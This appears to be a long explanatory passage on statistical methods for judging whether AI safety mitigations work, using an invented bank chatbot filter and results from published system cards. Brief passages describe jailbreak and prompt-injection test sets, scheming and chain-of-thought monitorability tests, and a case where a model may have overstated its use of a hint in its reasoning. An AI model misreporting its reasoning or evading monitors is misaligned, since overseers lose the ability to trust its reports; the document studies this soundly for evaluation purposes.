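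The usual remedy is a held-out set, which nobody uses while building the mitigation. Setting aside a random fifth of the prompts may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues expanded 79 basic designs into their 328 cases, so a random split would put variants of the same design on both sides. A developer who tuned a filter on one variant would get credit for catching another. Holding out whole designs, or prompts from a different source, is safer. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. If a model resisted prompts from the attacker used in training much better than it resisted the new attacker's, it had probably learned to resist that one attacker in particular.

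At the bank, someone outside the filter team should keep the 1,000 test prompts and return only the totals. The developers still learn something each time they see the totals, so the bank should log how often they ask for them. A prompt they have seen can move to a regression set, which checks that old failures stay fixed. For the same purpose, OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods.

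### Replacing an old set

Test sets also become less useful as systems get better at them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an older standard evaluation of disallowed content on which recent models scored almost perfectly, so it could no longer show small changes in safety. Researchers call such a test saturated. OpenAI's jailbreak test at the time was also nearly saturated. Across its four categories, the thinking version of GPT-5 scored between 0.995 and 0.999 out of 1, and its predecessor o3 scored between 0.985 and 0.995.

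By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had replaced that jailbreak test with a harder, multi-turn one, on which GPT-5.2 substantially outperformed GPT-5.1. Newer sets can also saturate quickly. On one set of prompt-injection attacks, the share that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the next mitigation can improve on that by at most 0.21 percentage points.

A saturated set can still reveal a serious regression, so there's no need to delete it. It just can't show that a mitigation helped.

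However, when a developer changes the test set, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. thezvi complains that this makes many scores hard to interpret. A developer can keep some basis for comparison by running the same model versions on both the old and new sets before retiring the old one. The GPT-5 system card did this, reporting results on the standard evaluation alongside those on the newer Production Benchmarks.

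If the bank writes a harder test set next year, it can still measure the filter's effect by running the assistant on that set with and without the filter. Suppose the assistant fails 14% of the new set with the filter and 21% without it. The 14% is higher than this year's 8%, but the filter still removes a third of the failures, as it did when it cut the rate from 12% to 8%. The bank can only make this comparison if it has kept a working copy of the unfiltered version.

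Replacing prompts on a fixed schedule, such as a quarter of them every six months, is better than waiting until somebody feels the set is too easy or too hard, because people are more likely to feel that way after a result they don't like.

### Old attacks and new attacks

Attacks recorded against the old version can make the new one look safer than it is. Suppose two versions of a system are each vulnerable to 100 attacks, and 50 of these work on both. If testers replay the 100 attacks that beat the old version, the old version fails on all of them and the new one on half. Replaying the attacks that beat the new version would reverse the results.

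OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra is also biased against older models. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Using a held-out attacker's prompts guards against Astra having trained on them, but it doesn't remove this bias, because those prompts also come from a set aimed at older models.

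OpenAI's second test gives better evidence. Its attackers adjust their attacks after reading each model's answers, so every model faces attacks shaped by its own weaknesses. Astra still did better than earlier models, and these attackers had played no part in its training.

However, adaptive tests are harder to repeat exactly. OpenAI expects results from its adaptive test to vary more as attackers get more attempts, and in August it described its GPT-5.6 results as directional rather than definitive. A fixed set is repeatable but dated, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

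Unlike a new model, the bank's filter can only remove replies, so it can't create weaknesses where the unfiltered assistant had none. But the people who wrote the recorded attacks had no filter to get past. Replaying those attacks measures how the filter performs against someone who doesn't know it is there, and a persistent fraudster will soon learn that it is.

For a fairer test, the bank can give a team of testers equal time with the filter off and with it on. Testers learn as they go, so half of them should start with it on. The bank should record every attempt, including the ones that fail. It can then add prompts from both conditions to its next test set. If it added only the attacks that got past the filter, the next comparison would be unfair in the opposite direction.

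## Running both versions alike and checking the grader

Even with identical prompts, an update to the assistant or the grader between the bank's two runs could change the failure rate by a few percentage points, and the bank's results improved by only 4 points.

### What to hold fixed

Before the first run, the bank should write down and freeze:

- the model snapshot, meaning one dated release and not a name that the supplier can redirect to a newer one
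- the full text of the system prompt
- the sampling settings, including temperature, the limit on reply length and whether the model reasons before it answers
- the tools the assistant can use, and the rule for retrying when a reply fails
- the grader's model and instructions, and the text of the policy it applies

A model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an audit in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A bank that had added a filter between the two tests would have attributed the change to the filter.

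Some test conditions are hard to hold constant. When Kaplan tested an unmodified model on different server instances, the results varied by up to about 3 percentage points. The bank should therefore interleave its runs, sending each prompt to both versions within a few minutes and choosing at random which goes first. If it ran the whole baseline on Monday and the whole candidate on Thursday, a change of server on Wednesday would affect only the candidate. The grader should also receive the replies in mixed order, with nothing to show which version wrote them.

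The bank should log each prompt, the assistant's draft, the filter's decision, the reply the customer would see, and the grader's score and reason. Kaplan kept every reply and later rescored many of them with a second grader that used a seven-point scale, without rerunning the models. With saved drafts, the bank can also pass the baseline's own drafts through the filter, so both versions start from the same text. This works only for single-turn cases, because longer conversations would diverge.

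### Old scores

Copying the baseline's score from an earlier report saves money but can distort the comparison. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a test of health advice built from 5,000 conversations, with responses averaging 3,311 characters. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.4 at 55.7% before any adjustment for length, with responses averaging 2,275 characters. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.6% on the same basis, which is almost the same as GPT-5.4's July score but 7 points below its March score.

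A different snapshot, reasoning setting or grader could explain a gap between the two versions' scores. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from recent snapshots of earlier models. This suits a customer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the one available today. But to judge a mitigation that a developer added in March, testers need the snapshot from March.

Test names can also mislead. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" but kept the evaluation the same, so someone looking for an earlier score under "gore" would miss the one listed under "violence". OpenAI also merged "hate" and "harassment", so comparing the merged category with an old score for hate alone would mean comparing different sets of prompts.

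Anthropic changed several evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview and reran them on its older models. It added 12 harder cases to a test of malicious coding requests, and the older models' scores fell because they didn't consistently refuse new requests to create ransomware. If Anthropic had compared the new model's score on the harder test with the older models' previous scores, it would have understated the improvement.

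### Null runs

A null run compares the unchanged system with itself. The bank sends its 500 harmful prompts to the unfiltered assistant a second time and grades the replies as before. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference comes from randomness in the model or grader, or from a fault in the set-up. If the first run gave 60 failures and the second gave 45, then 40 failures with the filter on would be weak evidence that the filter works. If the second run gave 59, the evidence would look stronger, although a single null run can match the baseline by luck.

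Kaplan used null runs throughout his study, which tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after various kinds of further training. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, asked in effect whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needed. Each of 40 versions answered the full set twice. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 pairs, about as many as chance would produce.

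He also checked where the noise came from. The grader scored 600 replies a second time and gave 98.5% of them the same label. In the comparisons he broke down, the grader accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore have improved his precision much more than using a more consistent grader.

Null runs are especially useful for small tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reports attempts to hijack models as they operate a computer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used extended thinking, attackers with 200 attempts per goal succeeded on 42.9% of goals without safeguards and 50.0% with them. The safeguards probably didn't help the attackers. All the 200-attempt rates in that comparison are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests about 14 goals, so one goal could account for the increase. A null run would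 show how often the result for one goal changes when the system stays the same.

A null run, which compares two sets of replies from the same system, can't show whether the grader treats two different versions alike. The grader makes the same kinds of mistake on both sets, so the mistakes cancel.

### Positive controls

A test that correctly finds no difference when nothing has changed might still miss a real change. To check for this, testers use a positive control, a system deliberately made worse, and the test must detect the difference.

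Kaplan trained two copies of Qwen on answers to 6,000 medical questions, one only on correct answers and the other only on subtly harmful ones. He then tested both on the questions about resources and access, which are unrelated to medicine. The copy trained on harmful answers gave the safe response 84.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the other copy. The difference was 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17, so the test detected the change.

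Kaplan also varied the share of harmful answers to see how much harm the test needed to detect a difference. With 75% harmful answers, Qwen scored only about 1 point lower than the copy trained on correct ones. But Qwen was reasoning before each answer, and when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same copy scored 30 points lower. Someone who tested only with reasoning on would have passed a model that behaved much worse with it off. The bank should run its positive control in the same settings as its real comparison, and should test both ways if anyone might later turn reasoning off to save money.

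Kaplan's rule for retries may also have hidden some of the harm. When Qwen reasoned for so long that it ran out of space to answer, he discarded the attempt and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers showed a drop of about 4 points.

The bank could make a positive control by deleting the fraud rules from the assistant's system prompt. If that version didn't fail more often than the normal one, either the prompts or the grader would be too insensitive to judge a filter. A large increase in failures is easy to detect, so the bank should also test a smaller one. If the version without the rules fails on 62% of harmful prompts and the normal one fails on 12%, the bank could send a random tenth of the prompts to the first and the rest to the second. The overall failure rate should then rise from 12% to about 17%,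 which is close to the size of change the bank needs to detect.

### Separating several mitigations

Suppose the bank adds the filter and puts a fraud warning in the system prompt at the same time. Comparing the old system with the new one would measure only their joint effect. The bank can separate the two effects by testing the system with neither change, with each one alone, and with both.

| Invented failures on 500 harmful prompts | Filter off | Filter on |
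|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60 (12%) | 40 (8%) |
| Warning | 45 (9%) | 38 (7.6%) |

The warning prevents 15 failures by itself but only 2 when the filter is on, presumably because both mostly stop the same replies. If the bank keeps the filter, the benefit to weigh against any harmless requests the warning makes the assistant refuse is 2 prevented failures, not 15.

Testing every combination of five mitigations takes 32 runs, so a team may prefer to start with the full system and switch off one mitigation at a time, which takes six. But this can make overlapping mitigations all look nearly useless. In the table, switching off the warning adds 2 failures and switching off the filter adds 7, but switching off both adds 22.

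Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used to attach a reminder to files as the model read them, asking it to consider whether the file was malicious. The reminder gave no additional security benefit for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic now applies it only to models that it helps. The test already included Claude Code's system prompt, so the finding doesn't show that the reminder would be useless without that prompt.

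For each model, Anthropic reports whichever score is better, with or without the reminder. This roughly matches how it says it will use the reminder, but picking the higher of two noisy scores adds a small upward bias. If the reminder does nothing and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the higher one will be about 1.1 points too high on average. Choosing the configuration first and then reporting a fresh run would avoid the bias.

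How much a safeguard helps can also depend on the model. On a set of attacks through web pages, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the share of environments with at least one successful attack from 80.41% to 7.43% for Opus 4.6, and from 0.68% to zero for Mythos Preview. Red-teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.6, so the comparison favours the newer model, but it still shows that evaluators can't assume a safeguard will have the same effect on the next model.

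Sometimes the second change is accidental. When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with and without the claude.ai system prompt, the thinking settings also differed. Testing all four combinations of prompt on or off and thinking on or off would separate the effects. Anthropic had already run the model without the prompt and with thinking on, as part of its average, so publishing those results separately would have been enough to isolate the prompt's effect.

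The prompt probably explains a good part of the improvement Anthropic measured. In long conversations about child safety, for example, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 86% of the time without the prompt and 99% of the time on claude.ai, where Anthropic had written instructions to address the weaknesses it found.

Safety training needs another kind of baseline, because almost any further training can change how a model behaves. To measure the effect of the safety examples, a developer can train a second copy of the model for just as long without them. In exploratory results from only 35 harmful requests, Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice cut refusals by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. If safety training raises refusals by 5 points when the same amount of ordinary training would have lowered them by 10, the safety examples account for 15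 points, but a comparison with the original model would show only 5.

### How grader errors distort a comparison

Two well-matched runs can still produce a false improvement if the grader makes mistakes. Call a reply truly harmful if careful human reviewers would judge it harmful under the bank's policy. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful replies that it marks as failures. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as failures. The reported failures include some replies from each group, so on average:

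observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If 10% of replies are truly harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful replies (its TPR) and 2% of harmless ones (its FPR), it will flag 9% + 1.8% = 10.8% of all replies.

If the grader's two error rates are the same for both versions, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. That factor is 0.88 here, so a true drop of 5 percentage points would appear as 4.4. In that case, the grader's mistakes make an improvement look smaller but can't create or reverse one.

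Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after a change. This is true of false alarms that affect both versions equally, but missed harmful answers still shrink the measured difference. One of his graders recognized only 77% of known harmful medical answers and raised no false alarms on correct ones, so it would show only about three-quarters of any change in the rate of harmful answers.

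If a grader's error rates differ between versions, it can produce a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both respond harmfully 50% of the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. One system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. This would happen if the grader flagged 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so they recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each system.

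Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. Graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. Another study found lower attack success rates for models that wrote longer responses. In their view, this plausibly reflects grader errors that vary with length. A new round of safety training could easily change both the style and the length of a model's responses.

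### Correcting the bank's result

Suppose the bank tries a different filter, which cuts out the sentences it recognizes as harmful and sends the customer the rest instead of a stock message. The observed failure rates are again 12% without the filter and 8% with it. But the edited replies are vaguer, and the grader often misses the harm in them even though a fraudster could still use many of them. Its TPR falls from 90% without the filter to 60% with it, while its FPR is 2% in both runs.

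Rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

| Invented results | Observed rate | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 12% | (12 − 2) / (90 − 2) | 11.4% |
| With the editing filter | 8% | (8 − 2) / (60 − 2) | 10.3% |

Counting the harmful replies the grader missed shrinks the improvement from 4 percentage points to about 1. The grader recorded 20 fewer failures with the filter, but it missed about 21 harmful replies with the filter, compared with about 6 without it. The number of harmful replies therefore fell by only about 5.

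The bank's original filter is unlikely to produce such a large illusion, because it only replaces whole replies. If the grader misses 6 harmful replies among the assistant's drafts, it shouldn't miss many more than 6 after the filter replaces some of those drafts. The risk is greater with mitigations that change how replies are written, such as safety training or a new system prompt.

### Estimating the error rates

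The bank doesn't know its grader's error rates, so it has to estimate them from replies that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The estimated TPR is the share of replies labelled harmful that the grader marked as failures, and the estimated FPR is the same share for replies labelled harmless.

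The bank should do this separately for each version. If it measured the grader only on unfiltered replies and used the 90% TPR for both runs, it would estimate the true rate with the editing filter as 6.8% instead of 10.3%. The correction would make the false improvement look even bigger. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, reusing labels across models assumes that the grader's errors don't change.

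Reviewers should label replies without seeing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether AI systems recommend products that aren't in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict and so biased people towards it. Reviewers also need to read replies that the grader passed, because any harm it missed is in those replies. This can take a lot of reading. With the editing filter, about 21 of the 460 passed replies are harmful, so a random sample of 50 would contain only about two.

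The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the reviewers label 50 harmful and 200 harmless replies from each version, using extra prompts to find enough harmful ones. If we treat the bank's runs as separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 4 percentage points before correction and about 7 after. The corrected estimate of the improvement is therefore 1 point, give or take 7. A paired test could narrow both margins.

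Most replies are harmless, so small errors in the FPR have a large effect on the estimated true rate. An FPR of 2% means 4 false alarms among 200 harmless replies. If the reviewers happened to find 8 in the sample from the filtered run, that run's estimate would be 7.1% instead of 10.3%.

Published attempts at correction have run into the same difficulty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately, using 48 labelled examples for each. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to show which condition was higher. In the study of product recommendations, one catalogue had only 3 labelled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

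If a grader finds no defects, the correction can't produce an estimate above zero, whatever the TPR. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions, which reported no defects although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction also assumes that the TPR is higher than the FPR, and the estimate becomes unstable when the two are close.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate the labelling to make that interval narrower. But the bank has only 1,000 replies to harmful prompts across its two runs, so its fraud team could label all of them and skip the correction. The formula is more useful when there are too many replies for people to read.

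### Response length and mismatched graders

Which of two models scores higher can also depend on how the scoring treats length. HealthBench grades each response against a list of criteria, and a longer response has more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points for shorter responses.

| HealthBench results from OpenAI | Average length | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
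|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 characters | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 characters | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 leads by 8.6 points before the length adjustment, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 6.1 after it. The adjustment is reasonable because a developer could otherwise raise the score by making the model wordier, but long answers sometimes contain useful information. The result also depends on the size of the penalty, since GPT-5.1 would have stayed ahead with a penalty below about 1.75 points per 500 characters. A developer should choose the penalty before seeing the scores and publish both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, as OpenAI did.

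Safety graders can rate longer replies as more harmful, because a longer reply has more room for a harmful detail. If a mitigation makes replies much shorter or longer, the bank should compare replies of similar length before crediting the mitigation with the whole change in scores.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking had a problem because two graders checked for different things. The tests measured monitorability, which is how well a monitor model can detect misbehaviour by reading the tested model's written reasoning. An answer grader determined whether the misbehaviour had occurred, and OpenAI compared the monitor's verdicts with the grader's. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat lower overall than GPT-5 Thinking, with substantial declines in two groups of tests.

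OpenAI then read the cases where the monitor and the grader disagreed. In a test of scheming, the monitor flagged anything broadly suspicious, while the grader counted only one specific kind of failure. In a test involving memory, the monitor often flagged reasoning that used a hint, but the grader counted the flag as a false alarm because it found no effect of the hint on the final answer. OpenAI concluded that much of the decline may have come from these mismatches, and said it would leave both tests out of future system cards until it had fixed them.

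That explanation is plausible but may not account for all of the decline. GPT-5.4's reasoning was substantially shorter than GPT-5's on both tests, and OpenAI's monitors generally do better with longer reasoning. OpenAI also says it can't fully rule out that the memory result has another explanation, which is that the model overstated its use of the hint.

Reading the disagreements was sensible, but developers should also read them when a score improves. If they check the grader only after a disappointing result, they will correct false declines and keep false improvements. The bank can avoid this by deciding before the runs how many graded replies its reviewers will read from each version.

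## Testing whether the difference is larger than noise

The invented bank's failure rate fell from 12% to 8%, but some of that drop could be luck. With another 500 harmful prompts from the same population, both rates would have come out a little differently. They would also have changed if the bank had sent the same 500 prompts again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation from the choice of prompts data noise, and variation in the replies to one prompt prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that their variances (a measure of spread) add up:

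total variance = variance between prompts + average variance between replies to the same prompt

Repeating a test on the same prompts shows only the prediction noise. Wang imagines two models that each give the same answer whenever a question is repeated. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would give the same scores every time, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the choice of questions typically moves a score like this by about 5 points.

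The bank's claim covers requests that customers haven't sent yet, so its test has to allow for both kinds of noise. A test on a regression set only has to allow for prediction noise, because the bank cares about those particular prompts.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

The standard error of a failure rate is roughly how far the measured rate tends to fall from the rate the bank would get with unlimited prompts. For pass-or-fail results, it is:

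standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts. The bank's baseline rate of 12% has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, and its candidate rate of 8% has a standard error of 1.21 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If the bank repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The baseline's interval runs from 9.2% to 14.8% and the candidate's from 5.6% to 10.4%.

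The bank should calculate an interval for the difference rather than judge the filter by whether the two separate intervals overlap. For the two true rates to be equal, the baseline estimate would have to be too high and the candidate estimate too low at the same time, which is less likely than either error alone. If the two runs had used separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.45² + 1.21²) = 1.89 points. The interval would run from −7.7 to −0.3 points, which just excludes zero.

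The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the measured one if the mitigation had no effect. Here it is about 0.03. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which amounts to the 95% interval excluding zero. The chance that the filter has no effect also depends on how plausible it was beforehand that the filter would work, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that this chance is 3%.

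### Comparing the runs prompt by prompt

The two versions actually answered the same 500 prompts, so the bank can sort the prompts by what happened in each run.

| Invented results for 500 harmful prompts | Failed with filter | Passed with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed without filter | 30 | 30 (fixed) |
| Passed without filter | 10 (newly broken) | 430 |

The paired difference is −1 for each fixed prompt, +1 for each newly broken one and 0 for the other 460. The average is −20/500, or −4 points, as before. But the standard error now depends on how much these differences vary:

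√( (0.08 − 0.04²) / 500 ) = 1.25 points

The 0.08 is the share of prompts whose result changed (40 of 500), and the 0.04 is the size of the difference. The 95% interval runs from −6.5 to −1.5 points, about two-thirds as wide as the unpaired interval.

Pairing helps because the two versions fail on many of the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, both would have failed on only about 5 prompts, but both failed on 30. A batch with unusually many hard prompts would therefore raise both failure rates and leave the difference almost unchanged. With a separate set of prompts for each version, the bank would need about 1,140 prompts per version to match the precision of the paired test.

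McNemar's test uses only the 40 prompts whose results changed. If the filter had no effect, each of these results would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would be about 0.002. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that runs this test. It calculates the exact probability when fewer than 25 results have changed and approximates it otherwise. For scores on a scale, such as severity from 0 to 7, the library can instead randomly flip the signs of the paired differences many times and count how often the average is as large as the observed one.

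The filter only replaces replies, so the assistant must have written worse replies to those 10 prompts the second time. The filter stopped 20 harmful replies in all, so at least 10 of the 30 fixes were also due to chance. Passing the baseline's saved drafts through the filter would remove this random variation. If all 500 prompts were single messages and the filter stopped 20 of the 60 harmful drafts, the standard error would fall to 0.88 points and the interval would run from −5.7 to −2.3. Reusing drafts wouldn't work for safety training or a new system prompt, which change the drafts themselves.

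Paired tests can be very sensitive when two versions are nearly identical, because few results change by chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether models have lost accuracy after changes that make them cheaper or faster to run, and reports detecting drops as small as 0.3%. The test it uses is one-sided, which means it looks for a change in one direction only. For the bank's harmful prompts, a one-sided test would halve the p-value to about 0.001, so the bank should choose a one-sided or two-sided test before it sees the results.

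People who have only the two failure rates can't fill in the four-way table, but they can estimate the paired standard error of the difference with a rule of thumb from Wang. In many of the tests he examined, it was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the bank example, the rule gives 1.2 to 1.5 points, close to the correct 1.25. But all his data came from tests of whether answers were correct, so the rule may be less reliable for safety tests with few failures.

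### Testing the refusal margin

On the 500 harmless prompts, the assistant refused 17 that it had answered before the mitigation and answered 2 that it had refused. The refusal rate rose by 15/500, or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.86 points and a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.7. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise.

The bank's rule allows a rise of up to 2 points, so the bank needs to test whether the rise is within that margin. The usual test, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test, requires the whole interval to lie below the margin. The filter fails it because the top of the interval is 4.7.

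The results don't prove that the true rise is above 2 points either. If it were exactly 2, the bank would still measure a rise of 3 or more about 12% of the time. Someone who wanted to ship the filter could truthfully say there was no significant evidence that the rise exceeded the margin. The bank should therefore decide in advance whether to require proof that the filter is within the margin or proof that it isn't. It makes sense to require proof that it is, since otherwise a team could pass more easily by running a smaller test.

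Suppose the bank had tested only 100 harmless prompts, and the filter had caused 3 new refusals and reversed none of the existing ones. That is the same 3-point rise, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. A report could say that refusals did not rise significantly, but this would not show that the filter did no harm, because the true rise could easily be 6 points. The bank should also report how large a change its test could have missed, as Kaplan did when he found no change in a model.

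Requiring proof also means that good filters can fail. Suppose a better filter raised refusals by only 1 point, and the assistant's own refusals varied as much as before. With 500 harmless prompts, the filter would pass only about 40% of the time. The bank would need about 1,400 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

The intervals also show how uncertain the tradeoff is. If the bank receives ten harmless requests for every harmful one, then for every 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, the filter would prevent between 15 and 65 harmful replies and cause between 130 and 470 extra refusals. If the bank would accept the tradeoff at some values in those ranges and reject it at others, it needs a larger test.

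### Repeating each prompt

Sending each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. In an example from Miller, where difficulty is spread evenly across the questions, using two answers per question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and using four cuts it by half. In this example, no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the data noise remains.

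Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers per problem can help a lot. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

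The bank would gain less from collecting more replies per prompt. Suppose a null run shows that 20 of the 500 results change even though the assistant is the same, and the filtered version's results vary about as much between runs. Prediction noise would then account for about half the variance of the difference. Four replies per prompt would lower the standard error from 1.25 to about 1.0 points, and even many more replies wouldn't lower it much below 0.9. Four times as many prompts would lower it to about 0.6, but people would have to write and check the 1,500 extra prompts.

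The bank should average the replies to each prompt before it compares the versions. If it counted four replies to each of 500 prompts as 2,000 independent results, the standard error would be too small.

Lowering the temperature makes the replies more alike, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful reply 30% of the time at the setting customers use. At a temperature of zero, the assistant might always give its most likely reply, which is safe. The bank's test would then record a failure rate of 0% for that prompt, although customers would still get a harmful reply to it 30% of the time.

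Lowering the temperature may not reduce the noise either. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%. The variance between questions triples, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

### Related prompts

All the standard errors so far assume that the prompts are independent. If the bank wrote ten versions of one request for a scam script, a filter that caught one would probably catch most of the others, so the ten versions would provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. For clusters of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of about:

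√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Here m is the number of prompts in each cluster, and ρ measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same.

Suppose the bank's 500 harmful prompts were 50 fraud scenarios, each in ten wordings, and ρ for the paired differences was 0.2. The factor would be √2.8, or about 1.7. The standard error would rise from 1.25 to 2.1 points, and the interval would run from −8.1 to 0.1. The improvement would no longer be significant, even though the counts in the table would not change. McNemar's p-value of 0.002 would also be too low, because that test assumes the prompts are independent.

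Miller measured how much clustering changes the standard error on three real tests of Anthropic's models. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into many languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and scored one model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Simple 95% intervals were about equally wide, but with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time. Pairing the before and after scores on each problem would probably cancel some of this noise, since a hard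 template is likely to be hard for both versions. It wouldn't cancel the noise that arises when the mitigation works on some templates and not on others.

One remedy is to draw random samples of whole clusters and see how much the result varies. Kaplan did this with his 30 questions, treating the six wordings of each as one unit. But the method works badly with few clusters. Qiu's 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time when he drew 40 programming tasks from two software projects.

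Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from separate data, such as earlier evaluations, and widening the simple intervals to match. With few templates or projects, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time when each score was the average success rate per attempt. They did much worse when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, so this correction isn't reliable for a bank scored on the best of many replies.

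The bank can avoid much of the problem by writing more scenarios instead of more wordings. On the maths problems, Qiu estimated that going from five variants per template to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

### Small tests and rare failures

Miller's intervals rely on the Central Limit Theorem, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. On a real test with 20 questions, some intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width.

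For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval, which uses a more accurate formula, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. For comparing two models on a small test, they recommend Bayesian intervals, which by default assume that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. These intervals generally did at least as well as Miller's in simulations of models with unusually high or low scores, even though the default assumption seems odd for a safety test, where failures are usually rare.

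Miller applies the central limit theorem to tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands, so their disagreement is narrow. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to risk the approximation. Their argument seems right for single rates.

The choice makes little difference to the bank's main result. The bell curve gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the paired difference, and the exact test gives 0.002. The choice matters more when failures are rare, even if there are many prompts. If a much better filter left no failures in 500 prompts, Miller's formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 0.8%, so up to 8 in every 1,000 harmful requests could still succeed.

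### Testing many categories or versions

Suppose the bank sorts its harmful prompts into twelve categories and flags any category with a p-value below 0.1. If nothing has changed in any category, it should expect about 1.2 false alarms. An exact test would give somewhat fewer, because small categories can produce only a few possible p-values.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it would lower the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.008. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to the same level, but is less strict after the smallest p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of flagged results that are false, so it usually flags more results.

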